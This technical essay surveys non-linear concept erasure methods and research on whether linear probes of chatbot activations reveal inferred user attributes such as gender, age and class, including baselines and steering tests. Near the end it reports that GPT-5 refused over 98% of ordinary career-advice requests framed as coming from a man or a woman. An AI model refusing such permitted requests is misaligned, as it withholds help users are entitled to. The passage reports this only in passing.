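A non-linear probe can still find differences between groups whose activations have equal means. Suppose that each activation is a single number. In group A it follows N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In group B it follows N(0, 9), which has the same mean but three times the standard deviation. With equal numbers in both groups, the best linear logistic probe gives every text a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69.

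A non-linear probe can use the distance from zero. The two groups' densities are equal at |x| ≈ 1.57, so the best rule predicts B beyond that distance and A within it. This rule correctly classifies 88% of group A and 60% of group B, or 74% overall. The restricted and full degree-2 probes described earlier could both learn it, because the exact log-odds for B are 0.444x² − 1.099.

A one-sided cutoff that predicts B only when x is above 1.57 is a linear boundary, and it is right for 94% of group A and 30% of group B, or 62% overall. This is consistent with the theorem, because linear guardedness limits how far a linear probe can reduce expected loss, not how accurate it can be. For a member of group B, a logistic probe with the score x − 1.57 has a loss of 0.21 at x = 3 but 4.58 at x = −3. The average of these is far higher than 0.69, so training would never produce this probe.

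Ravfogel and colleagues count an attribute as linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it more accurately than always guessing the majority class. Group membership in this example is linearly guarded under the definition in *LEACE* but not under theirs.

### Matching more than the averages

Kernel erasure extends the linear methods by applying them to functions of the activation. If x² is one of these functions, equalizing the group averages also equalizes the spread in the example above. But values that follow N(0, 1) and values that are +1 or −1 equally often have the same average and the same average square, and a non-linear probe can easily tell them apart. Kernels with more functions leave fewer such differences, but a probe that combines the functions non-linearly may still find one.

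*Shielded Representations* (2023) instead repeats INLP with a neural probe. If f(h) is the probe's log-odds, each activation moves along the gradient ∇f(h), the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest:

new h = h − f(h) ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²

This moves the activation roughly to the nearest point on the probe's decision boundary. For a linear probe with no constant term, it is the same as one step of INLP. A neural probe's gradient differs from text to text, so the method doesn't remove a whole direction in each round.

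Density matching tries to make the groups' entire distributions equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the difference between two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between groups small. It measures similarity with radial basis functions, for which MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. With γ = 0.5, groups distributed as N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) have a squared MMD of 0.577 + 0.229 − 2 × 0.302, or about 0.20, although their means are equal. LEOPARD worked better after LEACE, because on its own it had difficulty removing strong linear signals.

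LEOPARD was less effective, however, on a dataset of tweets whose race labels record whether a tweet is in African American English or Standard American English. MLPs predicted the label with 88.0% accuracy before erasure and 57.2% after, where chance is 50%, even though LEOPARD had kept only 15 dimensions. Two earlier non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced accuracy to 53.7% and preserved more information about sentiment. Both train neural networks to spread out the activations within each group until the groups overlap. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's result to its linear projection, which has to remove many dimensions when an attribute is encoded non-linearly.

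### How much the earlier methods left behind

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods with stronger probes and proposed their own, Obliviator. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n texts as

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity between every pair of activations, L does the same for labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when texts with similar activations also tend to have the same label. If K measures similarity with dot products, HSIC is zero exactly when the group means are equal, which is LEACE's condition. With a suitable kernel, such as the radial basis function, HSIC is zero only if the activations and labels are independent. For an attribute with two groups, HSIC is proportional to MMD², so Obliviator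 and LEOPARD are designed to reduce essentially the same quantity.

Obliviator repeats two steps. First, it trains a small neural network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the attribute while keeping the output's HSIC with the original activations high. It can also keep the output's HSIC with task labels high, such as a person's profession. Then it selects functions of the output that preserve the useful information and have no covariance with the attribute, and passes them to the next round.

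The tests used three datasets:

- **Bias in Bios** contains biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and with gender (53.7% are men).
- **DIAL-Sentiment** contains happy and sad tweets with the dialect-based race labels described above.
- **DIAL-Mention** has the same kind of race labels, and the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user.

After each round of erasure, Akbari and colleagues trained three MLPs and seven kernel classifiers to predict the attribute and kept the highest accuracy. Plotting this against task accuracy gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much useful information each further round removes.

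None of the earlier methods reduced attribute accuracy to chance. With BERT fine-tuned on each task, the best of them left accuracy 12 points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 13 on DIAL-Sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios. With the original BERT, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator reached chance in all these cases, but removing the last few points was slow. On biographies with the original BERT and no profession labels, lowering gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

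How much useful information was lost depended on the data. With DeepMoji, an older network trained to predict emoji, Akbari and colleagues lowered race accuracy on DIAL-Sentiment to 55%. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% when both sentiments had the same mix of dialects, but from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English.

The choice of probe can also affect whether an erasure seems complete. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased gender in a single round with one neural network. MLPs then predicted gender at chance level, but a kernel classifier was about 80% accurate. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the MLPs, these also reached about 80%. The first MLPs had failed to learn information that was still present.

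Differences between probes may help explain why results for the same methods differ. Using standard MLPs, Saillenfest and Lemberger could predict gender from BERT's representations of biographies with accuracy only 5 points above chance after applying FaRM and 3 points after KRaM. Akbari and colleagues report 8 points above chance for the best earlier method. Saillenfest and Lemberger also reimplemented FaRM and KRaM, so the probes are not the only difference.

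### A guarantee under ideal conditions

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a method with a theoretical guarantee against non-linear probes. They train an encoder that compresses each activation into a code, and a decoder that must reconstruct the activation from the code plus the attribute's label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it:

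loss = reconstruction error + λ × HSIC between code and attribute

A proof shows that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, no probe, linear or non-linear, can predict the attribute from the code. The code also keeps as much information about the activation as any code independent of the attribute could.

The proof assumes that the attribute is statistically independent of everything else in the activation. Social attributes rarely meet this condition. For example, gender is correlated with profession, and dialect with topic. The proof also doesn't show that training reaches the ideal state. In a simulation with correlated attributes, the code still hid the attribute but gradually lost the information correlated with it.

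All results in the table below are for biographies and the original BERT. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The other three are approximate and come from Simai and colleagues. Always answering "man" gives about 54% accuracy for gender.

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
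| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Encoder and decoder | 56 | 74 |

The new method preserves far more information about professions than Obliviator at about the same gender accuracy, although Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method. Their results also cast doubt on Akbari and colleagues' report that erasing gender from a larger model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter one, lowered profession accuracy only slightly when the erasure used profession labels. Simai and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced profession accuracy on that model from about 85% to between 50% and 70%.

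They also tested for dependence without a probe, by computing the HSIC between codes and labels on held-out tweets and comparing it with the values from 500 random reshuffles of the labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in 20 attempts. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 attempts on DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 on DIAL-Sentiment, where chance alone would produce about one. Some information about dialect therefore remained, but too little for the test to detect with 1,000 tweets.

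### Hidden overall, visible within a topic

An attribute can be unpredictable across a whole dataset and still be easy to predict within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses alone. To reduce this problem, they trained each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are correlated. Suppose the first value of an activation is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for messages about travel and 0 for messages about work. There are equal numbers of women and men, but women write about travel more often.

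| Writer and topic | Share of that gender's messages | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, travel | 75% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.75) |
| Woman, work | 25% | (1, 0) | (0, −0.25) |
| Man, travel | 25% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.25) |
| Man, work | 75% | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.25) |

After LEACE, women and men both have an average of (0, 0.5), so gender is linearly guarded. But anyone who knows the topic can still tell gender from the second value, using a cutoff of 1 for travel and 0 for work. Before erasure, women had a higher average second value because they wrote about travel more often. LEACE could equalize the averages and keep the topic only by moving women and men apart within each topic.

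The proof covers tasks and attributes with two classes each. If the task and attribute are correlated, an erased activation that keeps a linear signal for the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class. A similar limit applies to non-linear erasure. If the activation is fully independent of the attribute but still predicts the task, it must carry some information about the attribute once the task label is known. Obliviator and the encoder-decoder method both aim for full independence, so this limit applies to them.

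The experiments used image models. He and colleagues applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and in all four models, some information about the sensitive attribute remained among images with the same task label. They then tested chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier that saw only the erased activations did worse at predicting the tube than a guess based on the diagnosis alone.

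He et al. propose a variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each task class. In the travel example, it would leave only the topic, which could still predict gender with 75% accuracy. Their results may well carry over to text, since profession and gender are correlated in biographies, but they didn't test a language model.

### What a successful recovery proves

If an MLP predicts an attribute from erased activations of new texts, the original activations contained information about that attribute. Once fitted, the erasure methods described here compute their output from the activation alone, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot add information about the attribute. Edits that also use the person's label can add such information. When Simai and colleagues added a vector to push Llama 2 activations toward the opposite gender, a new probe's accuracy at recovering the original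 gender rose from 78.1% to 99.3%, probably because the direction of the push depended on that gender.

A non-linear probe can recover an attribute after linear erasure even if the model encoded it only linearly. In the travel example, the model encodes gender linearly, as the first value, and the second value contains only the topic. After LEACE, the second value is −0.25 or 0.75 for women and 0.25 or 1.25 for men, so the genders alternate along it. An MLP could learn this pattern and predict gender perfectly, but the erasure created it. Any linear method that achieves guardedness by removing only one direction would create the same pattern. INLP would keep removing directions until both values were gone, and the MLP would fail. The same activations can therefore seem to have a strong non-linear encoding of gender or none, depending on the eraser.

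The MLP probe may also be reconstructing a word such as "she" from the values the erasure left intact. Applying the same erasure and probe to an untrained copy of the model would help test for this.

A non-linear probe's ability to recover an attribute after linear erasure doesn't show that the model uses the remaining information. The model still could, because a later layer may compute the attribute from what the eraser leaves behind. This is one reason *LEACE* applies its formula at every layer when it tests whether a model uses a concept.

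## User attributes in role-played conversations and how much the wording gives away

A probe may only recover words from the activations, and this is hardest to rule out when the conversations are full of clues to the attribute. The best-known evidence that chatbots represent their users internally comes from such conversations. In 2024 Yida Chen and others at Harvard University trained linear probes on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, and the researchers took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. In October 2026 Garg showed that a classifier given only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations does about as well.

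### Two kinds of probe for four attributes

Real conversations with labeled users were scarce, so the Harvard team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. Age has four classes (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), education has three (some education, high school, and college or more), socioeconomic status has three (lower, middle and upper) and gender has two. In the team's follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that they dropped an initial non-binary class because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

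That episode suggests that the role-play reflects the two models' stereotypes. Some of the conversations also came from the model family that the team then probed, and Llama-2-Chat may easily recognize an "older adult" that it wrote.

For each attribute, the team trained a reading probe on activations taken after an added prompt about the user, and a control probe on activations from the end of the user's own message. The control probes were 91–96% accurate, two or three points below the reading probes on each attribute. The control probes are the better evidence about ordinary conversations, where no added prompt elicits a guess about the user.

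The control probes were also used to steer the model. Moving the activations along a probe's weight vector changed how the model answered. The follow-up extended this to several open chatbots and 120 user requests. Chen and colleagues report that steering changed the answers in the same ways as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested also rose gradually.

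Without further training, the probes trained on role-played conversations also matched real Reddit users' self-reported gender in 89.5% of cases when applied to their comments.

### A floor made of words and letters

To judge such scores, Garg uses the floor and ceiling mentioned earlier. Let T be the attribute, O a simple description of the input and I the full input. For a numerical attribute,

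floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains once O is known, so the floor is the largest share of the variance that anyone could predict from the simple description. The ceiling is the same share for the full input, and by the data-processing inequality no probe can beat it except by luck. The probe's share of the headroom between them is

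U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description allows, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything that can be inferred from the input. For categorical attributes, such as gender, accuracy replaces explained variance.

Garg's simple description of a role-played conversation consists of its single words, pairs of neighboring words, and sequences of two to four characters. Each gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the conversation and falls with the number of conversations that contain it, so "homework" counts for more than "the". A linear classifier learns to predict the attribute from these weights. Garg trained it on conversations from both generating models, as the Harvard team had done with the probes, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the conversations.

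| Attribute | Chance | Text classifier (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

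The scores of all four reading probes fall within the text classifier's interval. All four control probes score below the text classifier, and those for age and education fall outside its interval. The text classifier still scores between 0.91 and 0.98 when given only the role-played users' turns, so it can identify the attributes without the chatbot's replies.

This floor measures what a simple classifier can learn from a conversation's words and letter sequences with the probe's training examples. It is not a limit on the information they contain, because they nearly determine the conversation and so in principle reveal as much as the full text does. A better text classifier could only raise the floor. A probe that scores above it benefits from something the language model adds, either knowledge from its training or a computation on the text.

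### Why U is unstable here

For gender, the rounded accuracies give

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

which is close to the 0.27 in the table, a value based on unrounded scores. On its face, this means that the reading probe recovers a quarter of what the text classifier misses. But the floor could be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.94. At 0.89, U would be 0.45, and at 0.94 it would be 0. The two-point lead corresponds to only 12 to 18 conversations in a test set of the size Garg used.

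The ceiling is also uncertain. Garg can't estimate it for these conversations and sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. If some role-played users gave no sign of their gender and the best possible accuracy were 0.95, the same two scores would give a U of 0.67. Underestimating the floor makes U too high. Because there is so little headroom, Garg compares the accuracies directly and does not rely on U.

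U is much more stable when the floor is low. Garg also re-examined probes that predict the dates of works of entertainment from the creator's name and the title. The floor for this task is 0.16, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.28, and the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.79. U stays between 0.71 and 0.78 across that interval.

Garg proves that headroom, the gap between the floor set by simple features and the ceiling set by the full text, can disappear in two ways, and user attributes are prone to both. In role-played conversations, simple features already give the answer, so a probe will score high. In real conversations, even the full text may contain no evidence of the attribute, in which case a probe will score low. Neither score shows whether the model infers anything about its users.

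### From one generator's users to another's

Some of the clues may be specific to the model that wrote the conversations. For example, GPT-3.5 might have every wealthy user mention a yacht, while Llama-2-Chat might mention private schools more often. To check this, Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The comparison covers three attributes because the released data have no education conversations by Llama-2-Chat.

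| Attribute | Trained and tested on GPT-3.5 | Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Garg concludes that part of the signal is the generating model's style. For gender, however, the middle column shows that a text classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reaches only 0.77, so switching generators accounts for just one point of the fall from 0.95. The rest is probably because Llama-2-Chat wrote men and women less differently, or because there were fewer of its conversations to learn from. For age and socioeconomic status, switching generators lowers the score by five and seven points, which supports Garg's conclusion.

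Most of the signal remains after the switch. An accuracy of 0.88 with four equally common age groups means both models give older users much the same vocabulary. This overlap could reflect stereotypes the models share or real differences between age groups, and role-played data can't show which.

The switch also allows a better test of the probes, which is to train them on GPT-3.5's conversations and test them on Llama-2-Chat's. With a floor of 0.76 for gender, a probe that scored 0.95 on this test would have a U of 0.79. Garg's published scores pool the two sources, so there are no reported scores for this split.

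### Reddit comments and steering as a reply

The re-analysis removes the main support for the 2024 claim but does not refute it. The role-players were supposed to make the attribute visible, so the text was bound to reveal it, and the accuracies would have been the same whether or not the model had a detailed picture of its user. Garg makes this point and adds that a real test needs conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away.

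The Reddit result is the strongest reply, since no language model wrote the comments. But words reveal gender on Reddit too. For *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) collected comments by more than 10,000 Reddit users, 3,084 of whom had stated their gender. They tested a logistic regression classifier on this group after training it on words and short phrases from about 20,000 other Reddit users. It was right for 89.3% of the group, compared with 57% for always answering "man".

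The near-identical figures, 89.5% and 89.3%, come from very different tests. The text classifier was trained on Reddit and could use an average of about 2,000 comments per woman and 3,000 per man. The probe was trained only on role-played conversations and probably received far less text. A fair baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same role-played conversations and tested on the same comments.

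That floor could well be low. Garg's text classifier scored only 0.76 when it moved from one chatbot's role-play to another's, and moving to Reddit is a bigger change. If the floor were 0.76, the probe's 89.5% would give a U of 0.56, which would be good evidence that the model contributes something. But the floor could also be high if the comments often contain phrases like "my husband" or "I'm female". Gjurković and colleagues took some of their labels from such statements in the comments. The Reddit test also covers only gender, so it doesn't support the probes for age, education and socioeconomic status.

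High accuracy on Reddit can also hide systematic errors. The text classifier in *PANDORA Talks* misclassified 14.4% of women and 8.1% of men. Among the women it misclassified, 64% described themselves as "thinking" rather than "feeling" types on a popular personality test, compared with 47% of those it classified correctly. Among men, 29% of those it misclassified were "thinking" types, compared with 61% of those it classified correctly. The classifier had partly learned a personality type that is more common among men. A probe trained on role-played men and women could easily make the same mistake, and its overall accuracy would not reveal it.

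Steering, which moves activations along the probe's direction, raises the prices of suggested gifts step by step. This would not happen if the direction only recorded which words had occurred and later layers ignored it. The comparison with prompts that state the attribute is especially useful because it shows that stating the attribute produces similar changes. But the direction comes from texts in which wealthy users also talk about expensive things. Adding it may only make the conversation seem more luxurious, and that would also raise the suggested prices, even if the model did not treat the user as wealthy. Steering also can't show that the model relies on this direction when there is no intervention.

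Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis must pick out subtle cues among confounding variables. For a finer test, they deleted individual words from the user's message and measured how much the probe's prediction changed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you*, describes similar experiments with probes replicated from the 2024 study. One probe gave a neutral message a probability of 0.94 for "man", a score of about 2.75. Adding "dad of three" raised the score to 5.5, and adding "mum of three" lowered it to 0, or a probability of 0.50.

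The neutral score may mean that the model represents users as men by default, or only that a short message without clues differs from everything in the probe's training data. The two equal and opposite shifts are informative about the probe, but a text classifier with learned weights of +2.75 for "dad" and −2.75 for "mum" would produce the same shifts.

### What the activations add to the words

Garg compares a score from the text with a separate score from the activations, which can understate what a model contributes. Suppose a text classifier correctly identifies the gender of 80 out of 100 users. A probe identifies only 75, but these include 15 of the 20 that the text classifier missed. Compared separately, the probe scores five points lower. A classifier with access to both sources could get up to 95 right if it learned which source to trust for each user.

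Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this added value directly. They train one probe on the baseline features B together with the activation h, and a second on B with zeros in place of the activation:

gain = performance of [B, h] − performance of [B, 0]

Measured in cross-entropy, the gain estimates how much usable information about the attribute the activation contains beyond the baseline B. The gain is not reduced when the activation lacks information that B already provides.

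The experiments used a model's initial word vectors as the baseline and tested how well later layers predict parts of speech and other properties. For parts of speech in ELMo, the separate comparison showed a gain over the baseline of 0.20 bits in the first layer above the word vectors and only 0.16 in the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20, so the information lost in the second layer was mostly information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, too, information about parts of speech lasted into deeper layers than the separate comparison had suggested. For sentiment and named entities, both methods showed the same pattern across layers.

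This could matter for the control probes. They scored 0.91 for gender against a floor of 0.92, but the activations might still correct some of the text classifier's errors. Garg did not run a conditional probe on the conversations because that would require the activations, while the floor requires only the published texts and labels. On Othello-GPT, Garg ran both, and the conditional probe agreed with the separate comparison described earlier. Adding the activations to simple features of the moves raised accuracy by 18 points with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", but did not raise it with "black", "white" and "empty".

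Conditional probing also has a limitation, which is that it measures how much the activations add but not how much they could have added. Garg demonstrates this with small transformers that learn to combine the results of simulated studies. When the studies became noisier, the gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the model recovered about 95% of it both times, so the drop didn't show that the representation had deteriorated. Similarly, if an auditor moves a gender probe from long conversations to short questions, a smaller gain might only mean that the questions reveal less.

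Some probes clearly outperform classifiers that use only the text. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) used 903 synthetic prompts from 15 high-stakes areas. Every prompt mentions demographic information, either as an administrative detail or in a way that subtly presents it as relevant to the decision. The study trained linear probes to distinguish these two classes on prompts from one generator and tested them on prompts from another. The probes had an AUC-ROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that counts words and 0.71–0.72 for embeddings from other pre-trained models. The advantage held for both Llama and Qwen models.

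If we apply Garg's formula to these scores with a ceiling of 1, U is 0.61. This result probably differs from those for user attributes because of the task. Demographic terms appear in both classes, so their presence doesn't identify the class, and phrases that one generator uses often are less help in classifying another generator's prompts. However, counting single words is a weaker baseline than Garg's combination of word pairs and letter sequences, which might have narrowed the gap. The probes also detect how a prompt treats demographic information, so they provide no direct evidence that a model infers who its user is.

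### Conversations that would separate wording from inference

In a suitable dataset, simple text features should fail to predict the attribute while a careful reader succeeds. The most promising approach is to use different kinds of clue in the training and test conversations. For age, the training conversations could contain clues about school and work, such as homework and pensions, and the test conversations could contain clues about technology, such as whether the user's first phone had a dial or a touchscreen. A text classifier can't learn from homework and pensions what a dial implies. A language model may have learned this in its own training, and if it represents both kinds of clue as signs of age, the probe will transfer to the test conversations.

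This has worked for another property, the truth of statements. Garg trained a text classifier on true and false comparisons of numbers, then tested it on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Its accuracy was 0.49, about chance, while the published probes for truth reached 0.97 on the same transfer. That gives a U of 0.94, which is far more convincing than any result for user attributes so far.

A harder version would include users whose words suggest the wrong attribute, such as a 25-year-old who asks about her father's pension. A text classifier that associates pensions with age would do worse than chance on these messages, and the probe would succeed only if the model represented whose pension it was. U has no useful meaning when the floor is well below chance, so the probe's accuracy should be compared with chance instead. Probes can also learn such shortcuts. In the truth data, Garg found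 that a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 0.07 on statements that one number is smaller.

Constructed messages can show that a model can infer an attribute, but not how often it does so with real users. Data for measuring that should come from people who report their own attributes, and each person's conversations should all go in either the training set or the test set. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) provides a template, although it tests a language model's guesses rather than its activations. It combines all messages from each of 1,057 users, filters out explicit disclosures, and trains gradient-boosted trees on words, word pairs, topics and sentiment as a baseline for the language model.

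Topic needs a separate control because people from different groups ask about different things. In one of the two collections that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, participants started 19,981 of the 26,521 English conversations from one of 560 prepared messages, such as a request for cafes in Pondicherry. Comparing people who received the same opening message removes most differences in topic at the start. A probe applied to that message alone should perform at chance, so a better result would suggest a leak. Any later success must come from what the participants added themselves.

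Real conversations may have the opposite weakness from role-played ones, in that their wording gives away too little about the user. In the test by Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 beat the majority baseline on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. If a model that strong can infer so little from the full text, even a perfect probe might score barely above the baseline. Researchers would first need to find conversations in which people or strong models can infer the attribute but a text classifier can't, and then test the probe on separate data.

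They could train the text classifier, the probe and a combined classifier on the same set of such conversations and compare all three. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made a start on this by testing their probes on messages that only imply an attribute.

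## Attributes implied by names, jobs and real conversations

A text classifier trained on statements such as "I'm a woman" learns nothing about the name Emily. Its accuracy, the wording floor that Garg uses as a baseline, should therefore be close to chance on messages that give only a name. A probe trained on the activations for the same statements can do better only if the language model represents the name and the statement similarly. Probes have succeeded with names, jobs and tastes, but they have done far worse on real conversations, in which people rarely mention their age, gender or race.

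### From "I'm a woman" to a first name

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on messages that state the user's attributes and mention someone else with different ones. They added 500 factual questions and coding tasks that disclose nothing, and translated a quarter of all the messages into ten languages so that the probes would not depend on English phrasing. Across the three attributes, the AUC-ROC was 0.999 for Qwen3 14B, 0.995 for Magistral 24B, 0.990 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.921 for OLMo2-1B. An MLP probe was not significantly better on OLMo.

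Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes, without retraining, to messages that only imply an attribute. In one, a pregnant user writes that a poor Black man at a bus stop gave up his seat. The pregnancy implies that the user is a woman, but the only gendered words, "man" and "his", refer to someone else. They report that performance stayed high on such messages.

The name dataset used the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common last names each for Black and White Americans, with 25 messages written around each name. On Magistral, the probes had an AUC-ROC of 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from last names.

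In the jobs test, the user mentions one of 50 occupations and reveals nothing else. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' output for each occupation with US workforce data. The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Gender probe and share of women in the job | Class probe and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
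| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The weaker results for class may come from the labels. The class probe was trained on users who call themselves rich or poor, and an hourly wage is only a rough guide to how people describe themselves.

For tastes, they used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. They kept only the pairs that the respondents clearly told apart. GPT-OSS's activations put 80.3% of these pairs in the same order as the respondents for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement on class ranged from 88.9% for vehicles to 51.2% for clothes.

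### What the transfer rules out

Transfer from explicit to implicit cues is stronger evidence that a probe detects a representation of gender than accuracy on one dataset, however high. A probe trained on explicit messages such as "I'm a man" could score well on held-out messages of the same kind just by detecting words like "woman". It can't classify names that way, because the training messages don't show that Connor is a man's name.

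The figures may overstate how complete the transfer is, because AUC-ROC and Spearman correlations depend only on the order of the probe's scores. If a probe gave every woman's name a probability of 0.30 for "woman" and every man's name 0.20, its AUC-ROC would be a perfect 1, even though it would classify everyone as a man. The results show that names move the activations in the expected direction, but not how far.

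The link may also be an association between words rather than an inference about the user. In a sample of OLMo's training text, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the share of women among the people described in each occupation. This share correlated with the gender probe's output at 0.795, and the same test for sports gave 0.776. A model could learn that "nurse" goes with women, as older word vectors did, and apply it to anyone. A useful control would compare "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbor is a nurse", since a probe for the user's gender should respond only to the first. The messages about names, jobs and tastes were all in the first person, so they can't separate the two explanations. An and colleagues also found that the representation of a first name's gender follows real name statistics and shifts when a stereotypically male or female occupation appears nearby.

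For race, explicit and implicit cues may have less in common. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared probes for direct mentions of race in hospital notes with probes for indirect ones, such as a patient's language or country of origin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vocabulary words closest to the probe's direction for Black patients included "black" and "African" for direct mentions, but "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for indirect ones. For indirect mentions of white patients, the closest words included ones about Russia in all three models tested. This partly reflects which patients appear in the notes, and Hu and colleagues did not report testing probes trained on one kind of mention on the other. Still, a probe trained on "I'm White" could easily miss the cues another dataset uses to identify white people.

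### Right about the model, wrong about the person

A probe can correlate strongly with workforce data and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose that three equally common occupations are 90%, 60% and 30% female, and a probe ranks them in that order. Its rank correlation with the workforce data is 1, but guessing the more common gender in each occupation would be right for 90%, 60% and 70% of the workers, or 73% overall. The guess would be wrong for every man in the first two occupations, most of whom would be better off if the model made no guess.

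A probe that predicts "woman" for such a man is wrong about him, but it may correctly identify how the model represents him. An auditor needs to know the model's guess to predict unequal advice. Tonneau and colleagues provide evidence for this using only models' answers. They asked models to infer the user's race and compared the inferred race with the race the prompt was meant to signal. Wherever the inferred race had a significant association with the advice, that association was larger than the one for the intended race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the inferred race was associated with a significant difference of $1,239, while the intended race was associated with a difference of $238, which was not significant.

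However, a probe that agrees with stereotypes may still be wrong about the model. It could rank occupations just as the labor statistics do while the model's answers depend on something else. Checking this requires testing the model's behavior.

### Steering and career advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the probes' directions to the residual stream of their open models and asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. As they increased the strength, the answers shifted steadily from one option to the other. The directions can therefore influence a model's guesses about a user when someone asks for them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report no steering in their test of career advice, where unequal treatment would matter more.

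In that test, a user asks which of two jobs would suit them, one stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female, with 200 such pairs in total. The system prompt contained a stored "memory" that the user plays a certain sport, which the researchers chose because the probes associated it with men or women. GPT-5's figures were 82.7% for male-associated sports and 62.5% for female-associated ones, but the paper describes them in two ways. In one place, both figures are how often GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job, which would make the difference about 20 points. In another, they are how often its recommendation fit the stereotype. GPT-5 would then have recommended the male-stereotyped job in only 37.5% of cases with a female-associated sport, a difference of about 45 points.

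The researchers saw only GPT-5's answers, because its activations are not public. The result shows that mentioning a sport changes GPT-5's advice, but not that GPT-5 inferred a gender, since it might associate boxing with carpentry directly. They also say that the effect matches that of stating one's gender, but GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". Their comparison uses GPT-OSS, where the figures for men and women who stated their gender were 68.1% and 61.8%.

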